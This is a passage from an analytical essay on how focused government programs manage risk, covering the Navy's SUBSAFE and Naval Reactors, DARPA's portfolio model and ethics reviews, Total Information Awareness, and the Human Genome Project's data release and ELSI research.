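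The Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months later and limited how deep submarines could dive until they had passed its checks. The program covers only the parts that keep water out or help a submarine recover from flooding. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) describes the "boundary books" that list these parts for each class of submarine. Workers must sign records of the material, assembly and testing of each part. The Navy will not certify a submarine without these records, even if the work was done well.

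Three separate offices take part in certification. One manages the submarine's cost and schedule, another owns the technical requirements, and a third runs SUBSAFE and audits the work. Any of them can stop certification until the others have dealt with its concern. A program manager cannot approve an exception alone. An engineer with formal authority over the relevant subject has to identify the risk, discuss it with the other two offices, and decide whether it is acceptable. The Navy also keeps waivers rare by writing requirements that builders can meet, whereas NASA set some that it expected to waive. The three offices are independent of one another, but they all belong to the same Navy command.

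Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE certified. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) still lists Thresher and Scorpion as the only American nuclear submarines lost at sea. Submarines changed so much over those decades that SUBSAFE cannot explain all of the improvement. Sullivan thought that SUBSAFE would not have saved Scorpion, and the program's narrow focus leaves other hazards to other programs.

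SUBSAFE also decayed. Reviews in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy ordered the first of these reviews in 1984, when no certified submarine had been lost, and made the audit office independent in 1985. A focused program can drift even when its purpose stays the same, but SUBSAFE had staff assigned to detect such drift.

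Requiring submarines to stay certified is expensive. In 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that some attack submarines were sitting at the pier with their crews because they were no longer certified for normal operations and could not yet enter maintenance.

### Reactor-years and rocket launches

In 2003 the Columbia board credited the nuclear navy with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. By December 2024 the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program counted over 7,600 reactor-years and had 97 reactors in operation. Its ships had traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

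The navy's record of 7,600 reactor-years without a reactor accident is probably the best evidence for high reliability theory. If accidents happened at random at a constant rate, this record would put the rate below about one in 2,500 reactor-years, with 95 percent confidence. For a fleet of 97 reactors, a rate of one in 2,500 would mean an accident about every 26 years. The record therefore rules out a dangerous program but cannot distinguish a very safe one from an extraordinarily safe one. It also depends on the program's own judgment of what counts as a reactor accident.

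The board's other figures came from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow a rocket from the design requirements to the countdown, using their own analyses and laboratories, and send the Air Force a letter saying whether it is ready to launch. After the flight, they study the results and apply them to later missions. The board considered the corporation free of cost and schedule pressure. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches checked this way, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, and credited the corporation's work with significantly reducing engineering errors.

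This large difference does not isolate the effect of verification. The two groups may have used different rockets, and new models fail more often than proven ones. A military customer with a very expensive satellite may also pay for better parts and more tests, and wait longer before launching. The board gave no launch counts or dates, and a single failure in 35 launches would be enough to give a rate of 2.9 percent. The numbers came from a September 2002 briefing by the Aerospace Corporation itself. A fair test would compare launches of the same rocket in the same years, with and without the corporation's checks.

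The commercial figure is also badly out of date. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010, has completed hundreds of launches, most of them carrying the company's own satellites, with very few failures. Flying one design frequently can evidently produce high reliability too.

The board chose all three programs because they had largely succeeded, a weakness its comparison shares with most high reliability research. The comparison is therefore more useful as a source of ideas for NASA to try than as proof of what works.

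### A mature, well-funded program that regulates itself

Naval reactors are easier to run safely than spacecraft. They are small, fairly simple and stable, and they can withstand many disturbances without immediate operator action. NASA's team noted that they are designed to fail slowly, while faults in the shuttle or in a submarine's hull can quickly become catastrophic. In normal accident theory, the reactors are loosely coupled, so Charles Perrow would not expect them to have many accidents. The program had also developed 27 reactor designs by 2003, each drawing on lessons from earlier ones.

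Mature technology cannot explain the program's safety in its early years, though. Rickover took a new kind of reactor to sea less than seven years after the Navy set up his office. He had two companies work on different designs, one cooled by pressurized water and the other by liquid metal, and the Navy chose water after trying both at sea. This is some evidence that a focused program can move quickly with an unfamiliar technology and still be safe, but it comes from a small number of reactors.

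Secure funding helps too, because a program that has to fight for its budget every year might not be able to keep people for whole careers or hold ships in port. The Columbia board found SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures", and Houston thanked Congress in 2026 for its historically strong support. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors for fiscal year 2026. Even so, Houston also told senators that many important buildings date from the late 1940s and need replacing, and in 2003 Sullivan worried that staff cuts would leave the Navy without enough engineers to oversee submarine work properly.

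The case is weakest on outside review. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016) notes that the director of Naval Reactors is responsible by law for the safety of the reactors. He is also responsible for delivering them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, and its advisory committee review new naval designs. Beyond that, NASA's team found only occasional reviews of reactor safety by Congress's auditors and state and federal checks on some environmental matters. Most of the technical requirements are secret. Mueller and colleagues, who conclude in an annual report that the program has had no discernible effect on the environment, are members of the program's staff, and the director approved their report.

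Outsiders who were given access to the program were impressed. In the early 1990s, Congress's auditors spent 14 months examining its laboratories and sites, with full access to staff and records. They read more than 1,700 incident reports from its land-based reactors, most about trivial faults such as blown fuses, and found no significant deficiencies. The Environmental Protection Agency's harbor surveys also agreed with the Navy's. These results are good, but the audit is more than 30 years old, and because the program regulates itself, it depends on each new director being as strict as the last.

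The nuclear navy supports the claim that a single purpose and central control are compatible with safety, but it does not disprove the Apollo critics' argument about deadlines. Although individual ships have delivery dates, the program as a whole has no deadline. The hurried inspection of Thresher suggests that a deadline can still do harm in an organization with a clear mission.

### False steel tests and stolen exam answers

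Two frauds show how dishonest records can defeat these checks. The first involved hull steel, which falls under SUBSAFE more than Naval Reactors. In 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Bradken, whose foundry in Tacoma, Washington, supplied steel castings for Navy submarines, would pay $10.9 million to settle claims that it had sold substandard metal. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, later pleaded guilty to fraud. Prosecutors said she had falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel over about three decades. A colleague in the foundry's laboratory noticed altered test cards in 2017. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies but at first suggested that fraud was not the cause.

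SUBSAFE relies on signed records, and a false record with a passing number looks the same as a true one. Having several independent offices did not help, because they all depended on the same test results. The Navy would have had to retest samples of the metal to catch the fraud.

The second case involved training, which Naval Reactors considers one of its main defenses. In February 2014 the Navy announced that instructors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, were suspected of sharing answers to qualification exams. A sailor had reported being offered the answers. By that August investigators had implicated 78 sailors and traced the cheating back at least seven years, and the Navy was expelling at least 34 of them. The program audits its training sites every two years, but those audits had not exposed the cheating. Getting sailors to report their friends is harder than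 getting engineers to disagree about technical matters. The program's encouragement of dissent did work in the end, since one sailor spoke up and senior officers acted, but many others had kept quiet for years.

Neither fraud is known to have caused an accident, probably in part because the Navy's designs have large safety margins that can make up for some weak steel or a poorly prepared operator. Those margins also make it harder to judge the safety culture from the accident record.

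## The view that many small projects contain risk: DARPA

DARPA hires its program managers for a few years at a time and expects most of their programs to fail, whereas the nuclear navy keeps its engineers for whole careers and tries never to have a serious failure. DARPA's defenders consider its approach a sensible way to pursue risky technology, because each project is small, one manager can end it, and its failure does not cause the others to fail.

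The defense analyst Richard Van Atta told Congress in 2007 that DARPA depended on its program manager, the "technical champion who conceives and owns the program". William Bonvillian, who writes on science policy, repeated a popular description of the agency as "100 geniuses connected by a travel agent". *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) quotes both. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who managed programs at DARPA and briefly led its new counterpart for health, argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (2023) that an agency with no technical failures is probably too cautious. He considers failures useful if managers predict each program's chances beforehand and study what went wrong afterward. He excludes failures caused by carelessness or low standards because nobody learns from them.

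### How the ARPA model works

The US government has copied DARPA for intelligence, homeland security, energy and health, and named the copies after ARPA, as DARPA was first called. Azoulay and colleagues, who all took part in an official review of the energy agency, ARPA-E, describe a set of practices that depend on one another.

DARPA operates independently of the military services and has few layers of management. In 2018 it had about 100 program managers in six offices and spent about $3 billion. It has no laboratories of its own, so all the money goes to outside companies, universities and research centers. It can hire managers without following the usual civil service rules, and they typically stay for three to five years.

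A new manager talks to scientists and military users, looks for a problem that others have neglected, and proposes a program with a measurable target. In the proposal, the manager has to answer a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, including "What are you trying to do?" and "What are the risks?" If the office head and the director approve, the manager chooses the research teams. Most science agencies rank proposals by outside experts' scores, which tends to favor ideas that nobody strongly dislikes. DARPA's managers can choose without outside review. ARPA-E collects reviews, but its managers do not have to follow them, and about half the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded on scores alone.

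The teams report every quarter, and the manager can change their targets, add money or cancel the work. Canceling a weak project limits the loss and frees money for other work. In *Does NIH Need a DARPA?* (1997), Robert Cook-Deegan wrote that each manager was meant to put at least 20 percent of the budget into new work, and credited this to DARPA's "ruthless willingness to kill programs".

DARPA has not always been so quick to end projects. Heilmeier and Tony Tether, the director from 2001 to 2008, required projects to meet milestones to continue, but in the 1960s and 1990s the agency relied more on picking the right people. At ARPA-E, managers extended budgets and schedules more often than they cut them, although they were far more likely to end projects that missed major milestones than others.

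Nobody has shown convincingly that the DARPA model produces more breakthroughs than other ways of funding research, since breakthroughs are rare and may take decades to matter. DARPA has also given outsiders little access to its records. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers it had ever allowed into its internal archives.

### When a portfolio can afford failure

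A simple example shows why a high failure rate can be acceptable. Suppose an agency funds 20 projects at $5 million each, and each has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $80 million. Those odds are realistic, since Russell puts the unofficial success rate of ARPA programs at 5 to 30 percent. The agency spends $100 million and can expect two successes worth $160 million in total, a net gain of $60 million, even though 18 projects fail. If the projects are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If the agency put the whole $100 million into one project with the same odds, it would have a 90 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

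Milestones improve the result further. If they show that ten of the projects are hopeless after each has spent $1 million, canceling those ten saves $40 million.

This works because the losses are capped. A failed project costs at most $5 million, and the agency that chose it pays. Now suppose that each project also has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is 20 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $200 million, which turns the gain of $60 million into a loss of $140 million. Running many projects no longer helps, because it raises the chance of at least one such accident from 1 percent with one project to about 18 percent with 20. To break even, the agency would have to reduce the risk to 0.3 percent per project. Canceling a project after an accident would not undo the damage, and the victims might get none of the benefits.

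Milestones are a poor defense against this kind of loss because they end failing projects, and some of the worst harm may come from successful ones. The Institute for Progress' *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), a comment the think tank sent to the agency, called for safeguards against the misuse of DARPA's inventions because technology is becoming cheaper for governments and private groups to develop. It recommended adding probability forecasts to the agency's risk assessments.

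Heilmeier's question about risks can refer to the risk that a project will fail or the risk that it will cause harm. Crootof (2024), in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, gives the example of a silent submarine drive that uses magnets. A manager might answer that the magnetic fields could be too weak or the electrodes might corrode, which are risks to the project. A fuller answer would include the risk of setting off mines or disturbing whales. DARPA's manager for such a drive had already planned research on its environmental effects. But an agency could easily accept technical failure while being careful about harm, or the reverse, so its tolerance of one is weak evidence of its tolerance of the other.

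### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Its central project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to find terrorists by searching huge numbers of records for patterns that might reveal a plot. The records would include visa applications, car rentals, and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals. Private companies held most of the databases, which could cover the daily lives of most Americans.

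This was a focused effort inside a broad agency, and outsiders had trouble telling how large it was. A senior Pentagon official put its 2003 cost at $10 million, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003), that paid only for combining the various tools into a prototype. The office's 16 projects, any of which might contribute to the system, totaled $137.5 million.

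The report also gave an example of how the system might harm innocent people. Suppose it searched a database of one million people, 5,000 of them terrorists, and flagged 30 percent of the terrorists and, by mistake, 30 percent of everyone else. Investigators would have a list of 1,500 terrorists and 298,500 other people, or about 200 false leads for every real one. DARPA replied that it would use several checks in succession to reduce false alarms. But even an accurate system would have raised the other worry, that it would give the government a detailed view of private life.

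DARPA considered privacy early and asked a technical panel for advice. The panel recommended a citizens' advisory board and a large research effort on tools to protect privacy. The Defense Department set up formal oversight only after a public outcry in late 2002. On 7 February 2003 it created two boards to advise the secretary of defense, one of senior officials and one of outside experts. The board of outside experts answered to the department and could only advise. Senator Ron Wyden and the American Civil Liberties Union said that Congress still needed to supervise the program itself.

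Congress agreed, and the following week it passed an amendment by Wyden that would cut off funding unless the administration reported within 90 days on the program's likely effectiveness and its effects on privacy. The amendment also required the department to get congressional approval before using any part of the system or giving it to another agency, except for military operations overseas and foreign intelligence on non-Americans. DARPA changed the name to Terrorism Information Awareness, but later in 2003 Congress banned spending on the program, its components and any successor.

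Congress exempted from the ban work on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence against terrorism, which it described in a classified annex and paid for from the intelligence budget. According to *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report by a National Research Council committee, much of the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. Key projects got new names, apparently to hide what they were, but kept their funding and often their contracts. The committee based this account on reporting by National Journal, a Washington magazine that had obtained documents and spoken to intelligence sources.

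Research on protecting privacy did not survive in the same way. Engineers at PARC, a research center in California, had been developing a "privacy appliance" that would sit between an analyst and a private database. It would block searches designed to identify ordinary citizens, show names only to authorized users, and keep a tamper-proof record of searches. The work ended when Congress cut off the money, before the engineers could find out whether the appliance worked. It might not have, since protecting each database separately does not guarantee privacy once someone combines them.

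The committee concluded that Congress had driven the work out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions and weakened the public debate. The point about restrictions needs some qualification, because the 2003 law limited the exempted tools to use overseas or against people who were not US citizens. The rest of the criticism is persuasive. Congress ended the program but also wrote the exception, and after that the public and independent privacy experts could no longer follow the work. Dividing the program into separate projects should have made it easy to drop the dangerous parts, but it also helped another agency take them over.

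### Privacy rules and ethics advisers

In 2010 DARPA adopted privacy principles in response to concerns about work such as Total Information Awareness. It promised to examine how its research affected privacy throughout each program, respond openly to the findings on unclassified work, and have independent experts review classified work. Route Fifty's *DARPA sets privacy rules for its programs* reported that the agency had appointed an internal privacy ombudsman, planned a panel of outside experts and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the ethics of new military technology. According to InsideSources, the academy's report recommended early screening of projects, public engagement, continuing review and ethics training for managers.

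By 2019 one program, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), had gone further than the 2010 rules. It aimed to build drones that would approach unknown people near troops in a city, warn them and observe their response. A human would then judge whether they were a threat. URSA's manager, Philip Root, told Defense One in *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) that he met with ethics advisers before hiring any developers, whereas earlier programs might have considered ethics only at the end. Federal Computer Week (2019) reported that a panel of lawyers, philosophers and other academics met every quarter and gave written guidance.

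Crootof, a law professor who joined DARPA in 2024 as its first visiting scholar on ethics, writes that the panel asked for a system that operators could understand more easily and a display less likely to bias them. In response, the developers changed the design to give operators more information and more options, which reduced the risk of certain accidents.

Crootof described a more ambitious trial in a podcast interview, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024). She had served on the ethics group of an unnamed DARPA program. The agency planned to apply the group's advice in one part of the program, withhold it from another, and compare the results. It gave up the comparison because the developers kept wanting to adopt the recommendations, which they considered good engineering. The team that adopted the most recommendations was the only one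 to meet all its technical targets and continue to the next phase, and the program stayed on schedule.

This is encouraging, but it is an adviser's account of her own group's advice. A strong team may be more open to suggestions and also more likely to succeed, and the abandoned comparison might have shown whether the advice or the team's strength mattered. The developers liked the advice in both programs, so neither program showed whether an adviser could stop something a manager badly wanted. Crootof wrote that ethical concerns might end a program but gave no example of this happening.

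In 2024 DARPA began to make such advice routine. Its director called 2024 the "Year of ELSI", for ethical, legal and societal implications, a term already used for paid ethics research in genomics. Crootof designed an assessment for every program still in planning. An adviser, often an outside expert consulting for DARPA, would ask the team who might use the technology, whom it might harm and how someone might misuse it, then make recommendations. Managers kept the final decision. The advisers were independent of the project but not of DARPA. Crootof worried that staff might come to treat the assessment as a form to fill in and forget.

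DARPA has also made ethics a subject of research. Its *Integrating ELSI* (2024) lists Safe Genes, which developed ways to control and reverse gene editing, among the programs that used outside advisers. Safe Genes also brought people together to write a code of ethics for research on gene drives, which spread altered genes through wild populations. A newer program, ASIMOV, is meant to develop ways to measure how ethically an autonomous weapon behaves. DARPA requested $5 million for it in 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025, according to The New Republic. Better measures could help a commander or regulator reject a weapon, though a person would still have to make that decision.

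### Short tenures and products that others use

Crootof held her post for a year and expected her successor to drop whatever was not working. DARPA's *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024) invited applications for the 2025 position. Such turnover is deliberate throughout the agency, and Yerger's *A Case Study on DARPA* (2024) puts it at about 25 percent a year. New managers may revive a good idea that failed because it came too early. They may also repeat a bad one because everyone who remembered the first attempt has left. Repeating a failed battery design wastes a few million dollars of taxpayers' money, but forgetting a near-accident could be much worse.

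Short terms also make DARPA's managers less accountable. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a program's success or failure does not necessarily affect its manager's next job. The long term of the Naval Reactors director should strengthen accountability. Yerger adds that DARPA has a single manager oversee several projects, so an honest mistake may go unnoticed, and that managers who share a mission may be reluctant to contradict one another. It helps that the agency is small enough for colleagues to know and watch one another's work, but this kind of checking is much less systematic than the Navy's written dissents.

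Russell's experience gives another reason to doubt how much DARPA learns from failure. He writes that agencies of this type find it safer to avoid scrutiny because they have few career staff to defend them and "an agency can't be attacked for what it isn't set up to know". He wants them to estimate the risk of each project and track how many fail. A former manager still had to propose this in 2023, which suggests that defenders who say DARPA learns from failure are partly describing what they hope happens.

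The other serious objection is that DARPA passes its inventions to people it does not control. For example, the Pentagon expected to give Total Information Awareness to civilian law enforcement agencies. Crootof acknowledges that the agency cannot decide how others use its technology. She also acknowledges that its staff face no legal liability for the results, though she does not think they should. Designers can build in records of how people use a system, or recommend rules for its use. But they cannot foresee everything, and she doubts that anyone working on the internet's first protocols in 1969 could have predicted social media or networks of hijacked computers.

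The safety of DARPA's work therefore depends heavily on checks elsewhere in the Defense Department, and several of these have weakened. In March 2025 the department's research and engineering office announced that it was ending its social science research, according to Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025). Later that year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 118 to 30 and ended its contractor support, CBS News reported. By law, a weapon system needs that office's approval before it can go into full production.

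In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy that prioritized speed. It also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and ethical use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the term now includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February. These vacancies leave fewer people to catch problems that DARPA's own ethics reviews miss, though none of this shows that DARPA has abandoned those reviews.

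## The view that openness and paid critics keep a program in check: the Human Genome Project

DARPA took the term ELSI from the Human Genome Project (1990–2003), the first big US science program to pay for research on its own social effects. Like Apollo, the project had a single goal with a target date, which was to produce a reference sequence of human DNA by 2005. It differed from Apollo in putting its raw results online, often before anyone had checked them properly, and in paying lawyers and philosophers to study what might go wrong.

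Supporters of openness conclude that a focused program need not be secretive. NASA could keep the Phillips report from Congress because few people outside the agency and its contractor knew about it. If outsiders can see results as they come in, managers have less to hide and mistakes are found sooner. Paid critics add another check, because most outsiders lack the time and money to study a program closely.

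No single agency controlled the project. The Department of Energy (1990) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a joint plan that listed ethical, legal and social questions among its five-year goals. The plan assumed a budget of about $200 million a year for 15 years. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China also took part, but NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing.

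### Biologists who opposed the project

Many biologists at first disliked the idea of sequencing the human genome. In June 1986, Walter Gilbert of Harvard estimated at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that it would cost about $3 billion. Cook-Deegan (1994), in *The Gene Wars*, describes the uproar that followed. The geneticist David Botstein warned that the project could "indenture all of us, especially the young people" to something like the space shuttle, and the audience applauded. Robert Weinberg of the Whitehead Institute expected geneticists to find a few useful facts in "a sea of drivel". Many also feared that the Department of Energy's plan would take money from their own research.

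The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set up a committee to study the idea. Its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had written an editorial against big science in biology, and its members included Botstein and other skeptics. A private foundation paid for the study. Gilbert, the committee's most enthusiastic member, resigned in February 1987 to start a sequencing company. His departure made it easier for the skeptics to help redesign the project.

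The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) supported the project but changed the plan so that laboratories would first map the chromosomes, improve the technology and study simpler organisms, leaving most of the sequencing until later. Agencies would begin with peer-reviewed grants and move to larger projects only as the methods matured. The report also urged policymakers to consider legal and social questions early. Some opposition continued. According to The Scientist's *NAS Report*, the biologist David Baltimore urged caution in part of a keynote speech that same month.

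The committee's choice of budget shows that even a balanced panel can be steered. Botstein prepared options of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million a year. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, pointed out that people tend to choose the middle option and suggested adding one for $500 million. The committee settled on about $200 million.

The skeptics improved the plan, but they changed its methods more than its goal. Cook-Deegan reports that Robert Sinsheimer, who had organized the first meeting on sequencing the genome, thought supporters had added the maps mainly to gain political support. The skeptics spoke up at an ideal time, before anyone had a schedule to defend, and most had secure positions outside the agencies involved. They argued about cost, scientific value and control, which are easier to raise than a fear that a colleague's work is dangerous.

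### Releasing data every day

Geneticists usually released their data when they published a paper, and some waited longer. In 1992 NIH and the Department of Energy required the project's scientists to release data within six months. The much stricter Bermuda Principles came out of a February 1996 meeting in Bermuda, where the Wellcome Trust hosted about 50 scientists and officials.

Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the idea to researchers studying a tiny worm, who shared unfinished data to coordinate their work and catch errors. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed the same practice for human DNA. Laboratories would post any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases, the "letters" of DNA, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately.

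One delegate in Bermuda said that many colleagues were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see what had gone wrong in the previous two weeks. Supporters considered this exposure an advantage. Elbert Branscomb, who later ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the pressure on laboratories "punishment by public humiliation".

At a second Bermuda meeting in 1997, participants agreed that finished sequences should have no more than one error in 10,000 bases. They also planned for centers to exchange raw data and reassemble one another's sequences. Two centers would receive the same data so that they would compete to find mistakes. A center could reserve new regions of the genome only up to about three times the amount it had released the year before, which discouraged boasting. These checks were stronger than SUBSAFE's signed steel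 records because another laboratory could repeat the analysis or resequence the DNA.

Some leading scientists objected. Maynard Olson, who had helped write the 1988 report, boycotted the first meeting and said that laboratories needed more than 24 hours to tell whether a machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a large sequencing effort in Maryland, argued in *Science* that researchers should be cautious about releasing unreviewed data. Olson had just won one of the project's pilot grants and later praised its strict accuracy standard, so he does not seem to have lost his place in the project by dissenting publicly.

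Centers often fell short of the principles. In 1997 some were still releasing data only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration, and that sharing data well before publication mattered more than the exact timing.

The principles had no legal force, so the main funders enforced them by controlling who could take part. Germany's research ministry had promised a group of drug and chemical companies three months of privileged access to German data. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson as head of NIH's genome center, and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy warned the ministry that if it kept this policy, Germany would not really be part of the project. By the following year the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy. China had to accept daily release before it could join in 1999.

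Openness therefore depended on central direction. If each country had made its own rules, German companies would probably have kept their head start, and other governments might have demanded one for their own companies. But the funders' pressure also made it hard for their partners to disagree about openness.

### The race with Celera

In 1998 Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera Genomics, would sequence the genome before the public project. The company planned to sell access to its database, release data every three months and patent some genes. Skeptics of the public project said a company could do the work faster and more accurately.

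The project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. In 1999 it concentrated the work in its five largest centers. The two sides agreed to declare a tie in 2000 and published separate drafts in 2001. The race probably sped up the work, but it was not the only reason the project finished early. Sulston and Waterston had already argued by 1996 that the project could beat the 2005 date with small improvements to existing methods.

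The hurry did lower the quality of the first version. The public draft lacked about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most genes, and it had roughly 150,000 gaps. But the project kept its accuracy standard for the finished sequence, and by 2004 its scientists had cut the gaps to 341. Because they called the first version a draft and released the data behind it, users could see its limitations. The 2003 "completion" also depended on a generous definition of complete. *From reading to writing genomes* (2025) dates a "more complete" human sequence to 2022.

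The project stayed open throughout the race, although this helped its rival, Celera, which combined the public data with its own while restricting access to its own data. But the public project could tell its critics that scientists around the world were already using its results, and that nothing bound Celera to its promise of quarterly releases. Competition evidently tempted one of the project's main funders, the Department of Energy, to make a separate deal. In 1998 Patrinos and others there considered working with Celera, but the plan was dropped after the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out.

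### A share of the budget for ethics

Watson took charge of NIH's part of the project in October 1988 and announced at a press conference that it would spend some of its money on studying the social effects of genetics. He had not consulted anyone else at NIH. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, a nonprofit organization, Watson recalled promising 3 percent "without thinking" and called it probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

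Members of Congress had already raised such concerns with officials in private. The Department of Energy made a similar commitment only after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in November 1989. When the department still hesitated the next month, Watson warned, "If you don't, Congress will chop your head off."

According to Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, NIH's genome center began by spending 3 percent of its budget on ELSI and raised this to 5 percent in 1991. Cook-Deegan dates the increase to 1992. The Department of Energy stayed at 3 percent. In 1993 Congress required the NIH center to spend at least 5 percent. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, NIH had spent more than $58 million and the department $18.2 million. The department later closed its program, but NIH's continues, with about $23 million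 in 2021. The original promise made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research, as Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) note in *Adapt or perish?*

Most of the money went to outside researchers, who competed for grants. The first call for applications, in 1989, listed five very general questions, and many applicants proposed only conferences. A working group then drew up nine more specific topics, including privacy, fairness in insurance and employment, the use of genetic tests in medicine, and the history of eugenics, the attempt to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose mother had died of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, chaired the group. Its members did not work for NIH, but NIH and the Department of Energy paid the group's expenses.

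The group had an early success with cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease that affects children only if both parents pass on a faulty gene. Scientists found the gene in 1989, but a test for its most common mutation would detect only about 70 percent of carriers. If both partners were carriers, the test would identify both only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Geneticists feared that companies would sell the test widely before doctors could explain the results.

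They wanted pilot studies, but in 1990 NIH rejected the only proposal it had received, partly because reviewers thought it would teach them nothing new. Wexler's group then persuaded the genome center to lead a joint effort across NIH that funded studies at six centers. This is good evidence that paid advisers can change an agency's decisions, although the account comes from Cook-Deegan, who was a member of the group. The decision also concerned the medical use of a gene and did not require the project to sequence anything differently.

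The best-known result is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which prohibits health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. Dolan and colleagues count it among the program's concrete achievements. Earlier, recommendations from the program's insurance task force had gone into President Clinton's failed health care bill, and a 1996 law then stopped health insurers from treating a genetic prediction as a preexisting condition.

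ELSI research probably helped pass the 2008 Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, but patient groups and members of Congress had also campaigned for it for years. The act did not cover life insurance. It came long after the first genetic tests, 18 years after the ELSI program began and five years after the project ended, so anyone relying on paid critics to prevent harm might have waited years for protection.

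### Critics who could not stop the work

The main objection to ELSI is that it paid critics to study the consequences of sequencing without giving them any power over the sequencing. Some bioethicists worried that grants would make them dependent on the project, or steer them toward studying its applications instead of the project itself. Others saw the spending as a political concession that Watson was willing to make.

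Lori Andrews, a law professor who became chair of the working group in 1995, reported that Watson once said he wanted a group that "would talk and talk and never get anything done". But Andrews had fallen out with NIH, and Watson's earlier record suggests a more sincere interest. In the early 1970s he was one of very few scientists to support a national bioethics commission. Paying for criticism is also a risky way to protect a budget, because the critics may find something embarrassing.

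The events of 1996 are stronger evidence for the objection. Collins vetoed the working group's plan for a collection of essays on behavioral genetics. Andrews resigned in February. She accused NIH of interfering with the group's budget and public positions, and accused Collins of adding a genome scientist as a voting member without the group's approval. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits because it was not "a free-standing commission".

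Collins and Patrinos then appointed a committee to evaluate the program. The committee found the working group's responsibilities too broad for one body and recommended dividing them between a research oversight group and a policy committee under the health secretary. The working group's remaining members resigned, and later ELSI advisory groups had a narrower role.

NIH also became less ambitious about policy. *We have never been ELSI researchers* quotes one of the program's early goals, to "develop policy options". By 2003 a white paper from its advisers described the genome institute as a funder of research with no mandate to oversee policymaking.

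Defenders reply that a separate commission might not have done better. Congress had tried one, the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which met only twice before a fight over abortion ended it in 1989. A grant program open to scholars across the country is harder to shut down, and it keeps those scholars close to the science. Dolan and colleagues note that almost nobody had studied the social effects of new technologies in this way before. They suggest that the 1996 review may have moved the policy work to other bodies, including a federal committee on genetic testing created in 1998. However, they consider few of these bodies truly independent of NIH's priorities.

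These are good arguments for paying for the research, but they don't address the complaint about power. Dolan and colleagues' list of achievements includes better consent forms and rules for sharing data from later studies, but no change in how or when the project sequenced DNA. They concede that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy, which is notable because some of them work at a center that the ELSI program funds.

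Congress did have the power to delay the project. During hearings on the 1991 budget, Representative David Obey suggested that genome research might have to wait for better protection of genetic information. He did not stop the work, but he had Congress instruct NIH to develop policies against the misuse of genetic tests. The instruction strengthened the members of Wexler's group who wanted a more active role. The paid critics had more influence when someone with control over the budget shared their concerns.

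### A project with little physical danger

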